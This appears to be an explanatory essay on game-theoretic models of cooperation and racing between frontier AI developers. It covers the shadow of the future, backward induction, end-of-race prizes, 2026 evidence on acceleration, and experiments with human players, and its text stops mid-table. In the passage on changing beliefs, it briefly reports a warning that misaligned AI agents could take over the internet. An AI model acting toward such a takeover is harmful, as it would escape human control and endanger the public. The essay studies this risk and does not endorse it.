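# How repeated contact, shared institutions and public commitments affect cooperation between competing AI developers

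## Why expected future dealings make cooperation between rivals possible

In game theory, the shadow of the future is the weight that expected later dealings have in a decision made now. Two parties who will never meet again have little reason to keep an agreement they would gain by breaking, but parties who expect to meet many more times have a reason to keep it, because each can respond later to what the other does now. Political scientists and economists use the idea to explain cooperation between parties with no authority above them, such as states, or firms in matters that the law leaves to them.

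One such matter is how carefully AI companies handle their most powerful models. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. For each new model, they decide how long to test it, how well to protect it against misuse, and whether to delay it if the tests go badly. A developer cooperates when it keeps to an agreed or expected level of caution, and defects when it is less cautious than that in order to gain on its rivals. Two developers can hold to the same testing standard and still compete for customers and staff.

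### The dilemma between developers

Caution takes time and money, and time matters most to a company in a race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what the first company to market may win: a technical lead that it can patent or keep secret, early access to scarce hardware, data and talent, and customers who find it costly to switch. If one company spends less on safety to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut safety spending as well. The companies may end up in much the same positions as before, but with riskier products. OpenAI's summary of the same research, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives the example of a company that releases a new image recognition model before its engineers have tested it properly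 in the real world, for fear that a competitor will take the niche.

AI development may not have this structure. Being first is sometimes a disadvantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research. Lawsuits, regulators and customers also give companies some reason to be careful. Askell and colleagues analyze the more pessimistic cases, in which speed brings at least a moderate advantage.

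For those cases the standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither defected. The usual numbers come from Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, a study of how self-interested parties come to cooperate without a central authority. Applied to two developers, A and B, they look like this:

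| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The temptation, T, is the 5 points a player gets for defecting alone. The reward, R, is the 3 points each gets if both cooperate. The punishment, P, is the 1 point each gets if both defect, and the "sucker's payoff", S, is the 0 points a player gets for cooperating alone. Any numbers work as long as T > R > P > S and R is more than the average of T and S. The second condition ensures that the players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. The payoffs need not be equal for the two sides or even in the same units, so the model can apply to a rich developer and a struggling one, who may want different things from a lead.

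Suppose the two play once. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A's good intentions do not help unless they change the payoffs, and neither does a promise that nobody can enforce.

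### What changes when the game repeats

Suppose the two developers face this choice over repeated rounds, where a round is one period in which each chooses and can then react, such as one model generation. Each can then follow a trigger strategy, cooperating until the other visibly defects and then withdrawing cooperation, permanently in the harshest version. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised in 2025), the mathematician John Nash described the permanent trigger strategy in his comments on a draft of their report. He noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end, meaning that neither player gains by abandoning it alone.

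Whether the threat works depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The discount factor, δ (delta), measures this on a scale from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, a point in the round after that is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 points, and so on.

Suppose B plays the permanent trigger strategy. If A always cooperates, it gets R in every round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

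If A defects now, it gets T once and P ever after:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is the extra payoff a developer gets in the round when it cheats. The denominator is the difference between its payoff in that round and its payoff in each later round of mutual defection. With the numbers above, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. By cheating, A gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round. At δ = 0.5, all the later rounds together (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on) count as much as the present one, so the gain and loss cancel.

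Under permanent retaliation, a single lapse ends cooperation for good. The best-known milder strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the round before. It won both of the computer tournaments that Axelrod organised, the first with 14 entries and the second with 62. But tit for tat resumes cooperating once the rival has cooperated, so a rival can defect, accept one round of being exploited in return, and defect again. The rival gains nothing from this only if δ is also at least (T − R) / (R − S), which is 2/3 with the same numbers. The table gives the total value to A of three courses of action when B plays tit for tat.

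| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

(The book has 6.2 for alternation at 0.3, but its own formula gives 5.5. The ranking is the same.)

Tit for tat is more famous than the evidence for it warrants. It came fourteenth of fifty when the tournament was rerun about twenty years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and any strategy's score depends on which others are entered. The case for the shadow of the future does not depend on tit for tat's victories. Axelrod also proved a more general result: a strategy that is ever willing to cooperate first can withstand constant defectors only if δ is high enough.

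Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, even when δ is high. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that leaves each of them better off than the worst outcome the others could force on them. Cooperation is one such pattern, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every δ.

### Impatience and the chance of a next round

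Developers may give future payoffs less weight for two reasons. The first is impatience, as when a company with restless investors or a loan to repay values a gain this year above the same gain next year. The second is the chance that there will be no next round, because one of the parties fails, leaves the field or no longer needs to care what the other does. In the simplest treatment, δ is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when delayed by one round, multiplied by the probability of a next round. Suppose a developer values a payoff one model generation away at 90 per cent of the same payoff today, and sees an 80 per cent chance of still facing the same rival then. Its δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is well above the 0.5 threshold. If it lowers its estimate of that chance to 50 per cent, δ falls to 0.45 and cheating becomes the better choice, even though the company is as patient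 as before.

The discount factor, δ, reflects both how much a company values future payoffs and how likely it is to keep dealing with its rival. A change in either can have the same effect on δ. The difference matters to anyone trying to raise δ, because a rival can do little about a company's investors but rather more about whether the two companies keep dealing with each other.

A developer has to choose before it knows how long the rivalry will last, so future dealings can restrain it only if it expects them. Axelrod gives the example of a manufacturer on the edge of bankruptcy. Even its best customers begin to refuse payment and claim defects in the goods, because they no longer expect to need the supplier. By the same reasoning, rivals should be less willing to cooperate with an AI developer that they expect to run out of money or fall hopelessly behind, and a belief that the whole race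 is nearly over would weaken restraint among all developers.

Cooperation also depends on what each player thinks the other expects, because the threshold has to hold for both. If A is patient and expects many more rounds but suspects that B does not, A should expect B to defect, and A's own patience and expectations give it no reason to keep cooperating alone.

### Enlarging the shadow

Axelrod spends most of the book on how to play in a given setting, but one chapter covers how to change that setting. His first piece of advice there is to "enlarge the shadow of the future" by making dealings last longer or happen more often.

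Axelrod's main example of lasting contact is the trench warfare of the First World War. Small units faced each other across the same ground for long periods, and many defied their commanders by not shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. He cites an estimate that this happened in about a third of all trench tours by British divisions. In mobile warfare, a unit met a new enemy each time, so mutual restraint could not develop. In an essay adapted from his book and also titled *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod concludes that the foundation of cooperation is "not really trust, but the durability of the relationship." The comparison with AI companies is imperfect, because soldiers knew at once when the other side opened fire, while a developer may not learn for months, if ever, that a competitor has skimped on its tests.

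More frequent interaction makes cooperation easier to sustain because it raises δ, the value a company places on the next round's payoff relative to the same payoff in this round. Suppose a company values a payoff two years away at half of the same payoff today. If it and its rival can respond to each other only every two years, δ is 0.5, just at the threshold. If they can respond every year, δ is about 0.71, and if every six months, about 0.84. Shorter rounds also have smaller stakes, but the threshold is a ratio, so halving all four payoffs does not change it. Extra meetings shorten the round only if the companies learn what the others have done and can act on it sooner.

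Rivals can also divide a large exchange into small steps. Axelrod mentions arms treaties that proceed in stages, and the Israeli disengagement from the Sinai after the 1973 war, which Henry Kissinger arranged to proceed alongside Egyptian moves towards normal relations. Cheating on any one step then gains little compared with the value of the remaining steps.

The argument so far concerns two players, but there are more than two frontier developers. Cooperation is harder in larger groups, as Axelrod acknowledges, because the harm from one defection is spread over many players, the defector may be able to hide among them, and no single player controls the punishment. If a developer responds to a rival's carelessness by dropping its own precautions, it also hurts the public and the developers that kept their word. A response that affects only the defector would be better, where one exists.

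### Trust and the five factors

Askell and colleagues, who wrote their paper at OpenAI, start from the payoffs and identify five factors that would make a company more willing to cooperate. Each factor corresponds to one quantity in the model.

| Factor | What the company believes | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Rivals will probably cooperate | Higher probability of cooperation |
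| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate | Higher R |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone would cost it little | Higher S |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone would gain it little | Lower T |
| Shared downside | Everyone suffers if all defect | Lower P |

OpenAI illustrates several of these factors with examples from other industries. Makers of USB connectors gain little by departing from the standard, because their products would then be incompatible with most devices (low advantage). Electronics firms that switched to lead-free solder had little to fear from a competitor that did not, because European Union rules made the switch a condition of selling there (low exposure). The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island is an example of shared downside, because a failure at one plant can damage public trust in all nuclear plants.

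Three of the factors directly affect the threshold for δ, which is 0.5 when T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1. Lowering only T to 4 reduces the threshold to 0.33, raising only R to 4 reduces it to 0.25, and lowering only P to 0.5 reduces it to 0.44. S and trust are not in the condition, but they matter when a company is unsure what kind of rival it faces.

In a single round of the dilemma, trust cannot make cooperation worthwhile, because even a company certain that its rival will cooperate gets more by defecting. In a repeated game, it can. Suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B plays the permanent trigger strategy, and otherwise expects B always to defect. At δ = 0.9, A gets 30 points from playing the trigger strategy if B does too, and 9 if B always defects. If A always defects, it gets 14 and 10 respectively. The trigger strategy is therefore better when 30p + 9(1 − p) is more than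 14p + 10(1 − p), which means p must be above 1/17, or about 6 per cent. At δ = 0.6, p must be above 50 per cent. The more future rounds count, the less trust A needs for cooperation to be worth trying. A also needs less trust if it loses less by cooperating with a defector. At δ = 0.6, raising S, the payoff in that case, from 0 to 0.5 lowers the threshold for p from a half to a third.

Askell and colleagues write that repeated collective action problems are generally easier to solve than one-shot ones, because players can cooperate early to establish trust and avoid retaliation. They say their own single-round examples are therefore more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, though they add in a footnote that very rapid AI progress could make the real situation more like a one-shot game.

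The model makes three acknowledged simplifications. Companies either cooperate or defect, whereas real spending on safety comes in degrees. They defect on purpose, whereas a real company may neglect safety because it failed to foresee the consequences. And each company sees and understands perfectly what the other has done. This last assumption probably limits the model most. A trigger strategy can respond only to a defection that someone notices, and a developer that can cheat for several rounds before discovery collects T several times, which raises the δ that cooperation requires. Vague agreements cause similar trouble, since the parties may honestly disagree about whether anyone has broken them.

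### What can be changed

Anyone who wants rival developers to cooperate more has, on this account, five things to work on:

- how long the developers expect their dealings to last, which sets the chance of a next round;
- how often they meet and can adjust their conduct, which sets how far away the next round is;
- how fast the others see cheating, which limits how long a defector can profit from it;
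- who else reacts to it, since customers, investors, governments and other developers can all add to a defector's losses;
- how much else is at stake between the parties, such as supply contracts or joint research, that a defector would lose as well.

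## How an expected end to the AI race weakens cooperation

A trigger strategy deters cheating only if there are later rounds in which to carry out the threat. Some people in AI expect one developer to eventually build a system so capable that the others can no longer catch up or retaliate, which would end those rounds. That expectation can weaken caution years before such a system exists, even if nobody ever builds one.

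### Working back from a known last round

Suppose two developers know that they will face each other for exactly ten model generations, with the same payoffs as before (3 points each for mutual caution, 1 each for mutual defection). In the tenth generation no later response is possible, so both defect, as they would in a one-shot game. Both can foresee this, so in the ninth generation each expects 1 point in the tenth whether or not it keeps its word. Threatening to withdraw cooperation therefore deters neither of them, and both defect in the ninth generation too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier generation. Each developer finishes with 10 points instead of 30. Greater patience or a longer race would not change their choices, as long as both know which round is the last.

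The backward induction argument holds only if each player knows which round is last, knows that the other knows it, and trusts the other to reason the same way through every step. People in experiments often cooperate for a while even when they know the last round. AI developers also have no agreed final date. A developer that is sure the race will end, but not when, always sees some chance of another round, so it has no known last round from which to reason backward.

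### A chance that each round is the last

Uncertainty about the end does not remove the problem, however, because δ includes the chance of a next round. If β stands for patience alone and h for the chance that the race ends before the next round, then

δ = β(1 − h)

Suppose β is 0.95. If h is 0.05, the developer expects about 20 more rounds and δ is about 0.90. If h is 0.5, it expects two more rounds and δ is about 0.48, just below the threshold of 0.5. With these payoffs, cooperation fails once h passes about 0.47, even if the developers like and respect each other.

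An expected rise in h can undermine cooperation long before it happens. Suppose both developers put h at 5 per cent today but expect it to jump to 60 per cent four generations from now and stay there. If both therefore expect mutual defection from then on, regardless of what happened earlier, the generation before the jump is effectively a known last round. By backward induction, both defect today, even though today's δ is still 0.90. Cooperation is safer if nobody knows when the jump will come.

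### The prize for finishing first

So far the race simply stops. Most accounts of an AI race also give the winner a prize, W, which could be a lasting monopoly or a large military advantage. If a developer that defects raises its chance of winning by Δ, it gains ΔW on top of the usual temptation, and cooperation needs

(T − R) + ΔW ≤ (R − P)δ / (1 − δ)

The left side is the gain from cheating once. The right side is the value of the later cooperation that cheating gives up. Without a prize, the condition reduces to the earlier threshold. At δ = 0.9, the right side is 2 × 9 = 18 and T − R is 2, so cooperation fails once ΔW exceeds 16. With a prize of 160 points, this happens if cheating raises the chance of winning by just over ten percentage points, and with a prize of 1,600 points, just over one percentage point is enough.

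| Chance that the race ends each round (h) | δ, if β is 0.95 | Largest ΔW at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 36 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 16 |
| 16% | 0.8 | 6 |
| 26% | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 37% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 47% | 0.5 | 0 |

This formula is an approximation, and its simplifications cause errors in both directions. It counts the gain in the chance of winning only once, though a developer that cheats might keep its lead after being discovered, or repeat the gain if detection is slow. It holds h fixed, though the race would probably end sooner if both developers dropped their precautions. It leaves out the harm to a developer if its rival wins. It also assumes the prize is worth as much to a reckless winner as to a careful one, though the reckless winner may have a system that doesn't work or that it can't control. The formula is more useful for judging whether a change makes cooperation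 more or less likely than for predicting what a company will do.

### Short races and long ones

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a model to compare races that end soon with races that end later. Two developers compete for a prize that goes to the first to complete a set number of steps. At each step they also split market income in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays for safety at each step and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer skips that expense and moves at a higher speed, s, but risks a disaster that wipes out its earnings. In the main examples, the prize is 10,000, market income is 4 a step, safety costs 1 a step, and s is 1.5.

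The model has 100 developers, each using one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe (tit for tat). Developers tend to copy whoever earns more, and the model gives the long-run share of developers using each strategy.

In a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step and market income hardly matters. Two unsafe developers share the prize just as two safe ones do, but they reach it s times as fast, where s is 1.5. The pair therefore does better by being safe only if the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 per cent. For safety to spread through the population, the risk must be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent. This threshold is higher because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. Between 33 and 78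 per cent, all developers would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads. Han and colleagues found that unsafe developers made up 81 per cent of the population at a risk of 75 per cent and disappeared at 90 per cent.

Reciprocity makes no difference in the short race. The conditional developer needs exactly the same level of risk to succeed as the developer that is always safe. It starts retaliating after one step, but by then the unsafe rival is ahead and moving at least as fast, so the rival still wins the prize.

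When the race has a million steps, the prize adds only 0.01 per step, so ordinary income makes up most of the payoff. At the same 75 per cent risk, unsafe developers fell to between 13 and 20 per cent of the population in the two cases shown. Retaliation now protects the conditional developer from being undercut for years. By the paper's formulas, if nobody ever discovers unsafe work, the conditional strategy prevails over the unsafe one when the risk exceeds 25 per cent. The threshold for unconditional safety is about 64 per cent.

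The 25 per cent figure is too favourable to reciprocity. The model applies the risk of disaster to developers that are always unsafe, but not to conditional developers that have switched to unsafe work in retaliation. Applying it to both would raise the figure to 50 per cent, which is still below 64 per cent. The short-race result would not change, because the conditional developer wins no prize in a short race whether or not the risk applies to it.

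The model is also weaker evidence about backward induction than its subject suggests, because none of the three strategies counts the steps, so no developer can plan to cheat near the end. Reciprocity fails in the short race because the prize outweighs everything else, which is the effect of ΔW in the condition above. The result holds for more than two developers, and in larger groups carelessness spreads at even higher levels of risk, because at least one member is more likely to be unsafe. A disaster in this model hurts only the developer that causes it, so the 33 per cent line is based on developers' interests and ignores the public's.

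### A race that could end with any discovery

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) criticise that approach for assuming that a kind of natural selection weeds out unsafe developers. Their model has two states, one ahead of the other, that make deliberate choices. In each period, both states decide whether to fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery at the frontier has a fixed chance of being "transformative AI", which ends the game. From then on, the winner receives a benefit every period and the loser suffers a loss.

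This amounts to a hazard rate, the probability that the race ends in a given period. In one of the draft's illustrations, research produces a discovery in 40 per cent of periods, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the last. If only the leader does research, the race has a 4 per cent chance of ending each period. Future payoffs keep 95 per cent of their value each period, so the combined discount factor δ is about 0.91 (0.95 × 0.96).

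The states can avoid an all-out race if the laggard agrees to stop its research and the leader agrees to share an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on. With the numbers above, the deal works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and at three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share.

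In Stafford and Trager's model, higher stakes can help cooperation, which the ΔW condition does not allow for. When they cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader stopped sharing, whatever the gap, because a race had become less frightening. The prize still tempts the leader to race, but the prospect of losing it is a reason to cooperate. The prize has to be distant, though, because such a deal requires, among other conditions, a low enough chance that any one discovery will be the last.

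A deal in which the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race is more fragile than one in which they share technology. As the gap grows, the laggard eventually falls too far behind to be a threat, so the payments stop. A laggard that foresees this will break the deal shortly before then, so the leader will stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning repeats back to the start of the deal. This is backward induction without a fixed end date. It is most damaging when discoveries come quickly, because the laggard can then predict when the payments will stop. Sharing technology avoids the problem by preserving the laggard's ability to race. AI developers likewise have a reason to reject an arrangement that would leave them unable to respond later.

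### A finish line or a perpetual race

All of this matters only if AI development has something like an endpoint. In 2019, Askell and colleagues called the case for a definite endpoint speculative. They thought development might be a perpetual race, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead. In such a race, a lead lasts until a competitor's next release. That is still valuable enough for companies to hurry, but it is closer to the ordinary temptation T than to a prize W, and a company that cheats has to face the same competitors in the next round.

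The argument that the race will end depends on how fast AI advances. If one system were a sudden leap, its owner could be years ahead of everyone else. Askell and colleagues give the example of a company that acquires tools for cyber attack and defence more than a decade ahead of current ones. Their remark about one-shot games also applies to smooth but very fast progress, since regulators and courts may be too slow to respond before the next advance. Competitors have the same difficulty, because a repeated game requires time to notice what the other side did and respond to it. Very rapid progress can leave too little time for this even if the race formally continues.

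A perpetual race can also end for some of its participants. According to economic work that Askell and colleagues cite, such races tend to collapse into a monopoly held by the leader. This might make the leader more cautious, because a company well ahead of its nearest rival has less reason to trade safety for speed. But that caution would disappear if a rival came close.

### What the evidence from 2026 suggests

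Developers now publish target dates for automating AI research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An AI that does AI research is the usual candidate for the race's finish line because it could speed up its own improvement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation.

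OpenAI's data show that much of the work still depended on people. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they had needed human intervention at least once in more than half of cases. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. OpenAI also expected computing power to become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks eased.

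A target date is also much less certain than a known last round. Suppose a developer sees an even chance that an automated researcher will settle the race by March 2028, and expects three model generations (rounds) by then. The chance that the race ends in any given round is then about 21 per cent, since 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is roughly a half. If that chance stays the same afterwards, δ is about 0.75 and cooperation survives as long as ΔW is below about 4. Some cooperation is therefore still possible, provided the prize is not too large.

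The most striking sign of fast progress comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns to predict text. Researchers measure progress at this stage by loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's loss figures for 13 models tested on the same unseen code. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects that a similar burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

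The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation as the default to rule out first. gw points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated research at about the time of the break. If this explains the steep line, the line should flatten. Loss is also an incomplete guide to capability. The older OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, yet Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from later training.

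Broader measures show smaller jumps. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observed that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The research institute Epoch AI found that the 2024 acceleration did not appear on one of its four measures, a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. OpenAI overtook the others after its speed-up, and Anthropic caught up after its own about a year later. One would expect this pattern in a perpetual race, where a breakthrough puts one company ahead only until a rival makes a similar gain.

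Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also evidence about whether a leader has escaped its followers, because it has not if freely available models keep following it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight models with the same pretraining loss still improved at about half the pace of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. A follower can therefore make substantial progress without matching the leader's pretraining. But the estimate measures how fast open models improve, not how far they trail the closed frontier, and measuring that distance in months can mislead when the pace changes. At the new rate in OpenAI's data, a six-month lag is the same gap in loss as a lag of three and a half years at the old rate.

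It is unclear whether AI can keep speeding up AI research for long enough to produce a decisive lead. In the strongest version of this feedback loop, a "software-only intelligence explosion", AI keeps improving AI software without any more hardware. One objection is that many software improvements help only in very large training runs, so they would run out if hardware stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure progress, and asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the matter.

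The evidence suggests that h is higher than it was a few years ago and is still rising, but not that the last round is known. Changes of leader are evidence against the idea that a lead of a few months is already permanent, but they cannot show what would happen if one company automated its research first.

### Changing what developers believe

Because cooperation depends on what developers expect, correcting a false expectation can restore it without changing anything else. Suppose two developers each think the race has a 50 per cent chance of ending each round, when the true figure is 10 per cent. They will defect even with no prize at stake. If both learn the truth, and each knows the other has learned it, δ rises from 0.48 to about 0.86 and cooperation can withstand a ΔW of nearly 10.

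Askell and colleagues put accurate beliefs first among their strategies for improving cooperation. They mention that companies may overestimate how much their interests conflict, or focus unduly on getting ahead of others at the expense of what everyone could gain. They also stress common knowledge, because companies that share a concern about safety may still fail to act on it if none of them knows that the others share it.

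Han and colleagues conclude that advertising the imminent arrival of human-level AI might speed up the race and reduce precautions. They see this as support for earlier arguments, including a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the rhetoric of an AI race, that the way people describe the competition can influence its outcome. The argument is plausible, but the model does not test it. The model sets the length of the race and gives the simulated developers no beliefs about it, so it is an inference that believing a race is short has the same effect as a short race.

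Talk of an approaching end can also strengthen cooperation if the end looks like a disaster. Amodei described faster progress in an essay asking the industry to slow down, because he feared that a more capable swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. A developer that believes this expects less benefit from winning recklessly and more harm from mutual defection. In the model, W and P both fall, which favours cooperation even as h rises. The effect of warning that the end is near therefore depends on whether rivals expect a prize or a disaster.

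Persuading developers that the AI race has no end will not preserve cooperation if it does have one. Developers see their own unreleased models and internal measurements long before outsiders do, so false reassurances would be unlikely to convince them. They would also struggle to reassure each other, because a company that privately believes it is about to win has a strong reason to tell its competitors that the race will go on for decades, and they know this.

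The remaining option in that case is to change the game. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) proposes staged deployment, in which developers advance through agreed levels of capability together so that none can win alone. This would lower Δ, the amount by which cheating once raises a developer's chance of winning. Young only sketches the argument that cooperation would then be stable. The argument uses a theorem that assumes perfect monitoring, but the audits in the model miss a fifth of the defectors they examine.

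Developers could also slow the race. Ivanov estimates that a cap on pretraining loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if results from open-weight models carry over to closed ones. If halving the pace also halved the chance that the race ends in each round, from 30 to 15 per cent, the largest ΔW at which cooperation holds would rise from about 2 to about 6. But developers would have to agree on the cap while the chance was still 30 per cent and cooperation held only up to a ΔW of about 2.

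## What experiments with human players show about longer horizons

Outsiders cannot measure a company's discount factor, δ, so it is hard to tell from company records whether rivals cooperate more when they expect more dealings. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set δ directly. Two volunteers play the prisoner's dilemma for money, and after each round a die or a random number decides whether the same pair plays again. If the chance of another round is 3/4, δ is also 3/4, since the time between rounds is too short for impatience to matter. The pair can expect to play 1/(1 − δ) rounds, four in this case, but never knows during a round whether it is the last. All the rounds between one pair make up a match. When it ends, the players start a new one with different partners.

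Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. When they raised the chance of another round from 10.5 to 89.5 per cent, first-round cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 per cent. In a larger follow-up in 1983, first-round cooperation was 37 per cent when the chance of another round was 50 per cent, and 29 per cent when it was 89.5 per cent. But their volunteers played against the experimenter rather than each other, and their pay did not rise in proportion to their points.

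### Random endings and fixed endings

Dal Bó corrected these faults in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005). He had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play each other anonymously for an average of about $19 each, and no two met in more than one match. In half of the sessions, the chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, he announced a fixed length of one, two or four rounds, to match the expected lengths of the random games. The fixed games controlled for the possibility that people might cooperate more in longer games simply because they are longer, whether or not anyone can still retaliate at the end.

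After the first three matches, when the students were still learning, they cooperated about 9 per cent of the time in one-shot games, 27 per cent when the chance of another round (δ) was 1/2, and 38 per cent when it was 3/4. They also cooperated more in games that ended at random than in games with a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length.

| Expected length | Round | Random ending | Fixed ending |
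|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | First | 31% | 13% |
| 2 rounds | Second | 26% | 7% |
| 4 rounds | First | 46% | 35% |
| 4 rounds | Fourth | 35% | 11% |

In the last round of the four-round games, the students cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. They cooperated more in games with random endings, but not because they expected those games to last longer. When Dal Bó asked for estimates of the length, 93 per cent gave the right number or a lower one.

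He also used two sets of payoffs that put the threshold for δ on either side of 1/2. With T = 100, R = 65 and P = 35, the threshold is 35/65, or 0.54. With R = 75 and P = 45, it is 25/55, or 0.45. At δ = 1/2, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds in the first game, where δ is below the threshold, and 19 per cent in the second, where it is above. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but most rounds in the second game still lacked mutual cooperation.

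Some later comparisons of random and fixed endings are less clear. The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; final version 2018) mentions a public-good experiment in which random endings did not raise contributions. The survey also pools the raw data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. The early experiments may have found so little because, in these data, people respond weakly to δ in their first match and much more strongly after practice. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the survey's estimates imply that raising δ from 0 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 43 to 58 per cent in a player's first match, and from 10 to 75 per cent in the fifteenth.

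### Why passing the threshold is not enough

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave 266 New York University students far more practice, with each playing 23 to 77 matches. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and the reward for mutual cooperation, R, took one of three values. The table shows how often the students cooperated in the first round, averaged over all matches.

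| R | Threshold for δ | Cooperation at δ = 0.5 | Cooperation at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 39% | 85% |

Only the game with R = 32 and δ = 0.5 has a δ below its threshold. Cooperation in that game started at 29 per cent and fell to about 6 per cent as students gained experience. In the other five games δ meets the threshold, but most students still defected in three of them, including one where δ was six times the threshold.

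Because mutual defection remains an equilibrium even at a high δ, a player has to guess which outcome the other expects. Researchers therefore calculate how much trust a player needs before cooperation is worth trying, where trust is again the probability that the other follows the permanent trigger strategy and does not simply defect. In general, the lowest sufficient probability is

p* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − P)δ/(1 − δ) − (T − R)]

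Here P − S is the loss from cooperating once with a defector. The rest of the denominator is the net gain from cooperating with a cooperator, which is the later rewards minus the temptation given up now. If δ is below the threshold, there is no net gain and p* is set at 1, since no amount of confidence would justify cooperating. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 at δ = 0.75, p* is 1/(1 + 6 − 2), or 20 per cent. Just above the threshold, p* falls steeply, from 100 per cent at δ = 0.5 to 69 per cent at 0.55.

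Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant when p* is below one half, which means a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or not should cooperate. With these payoffs, δ must be above 0.6 for cooperation to be risk dominant, not just above the threshold of 0.5. In the pooled data, people cooperated in the first round of their seventh match 14 per cent of the time when δ was below the game's threshold, 49 per cent when it was above, and 56 per cent when cooperation was also risk dominant. When δ was above the threshold but cooperation was not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games.

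The effect of risk is easiest to see in games that share a threshold. The pooled data include four such games. After rescaling, all four have T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.75, and they differ only in S, the payoff for cooperating when the other player defects.

| S | p* | First-round cooperation, seventh match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 59% |
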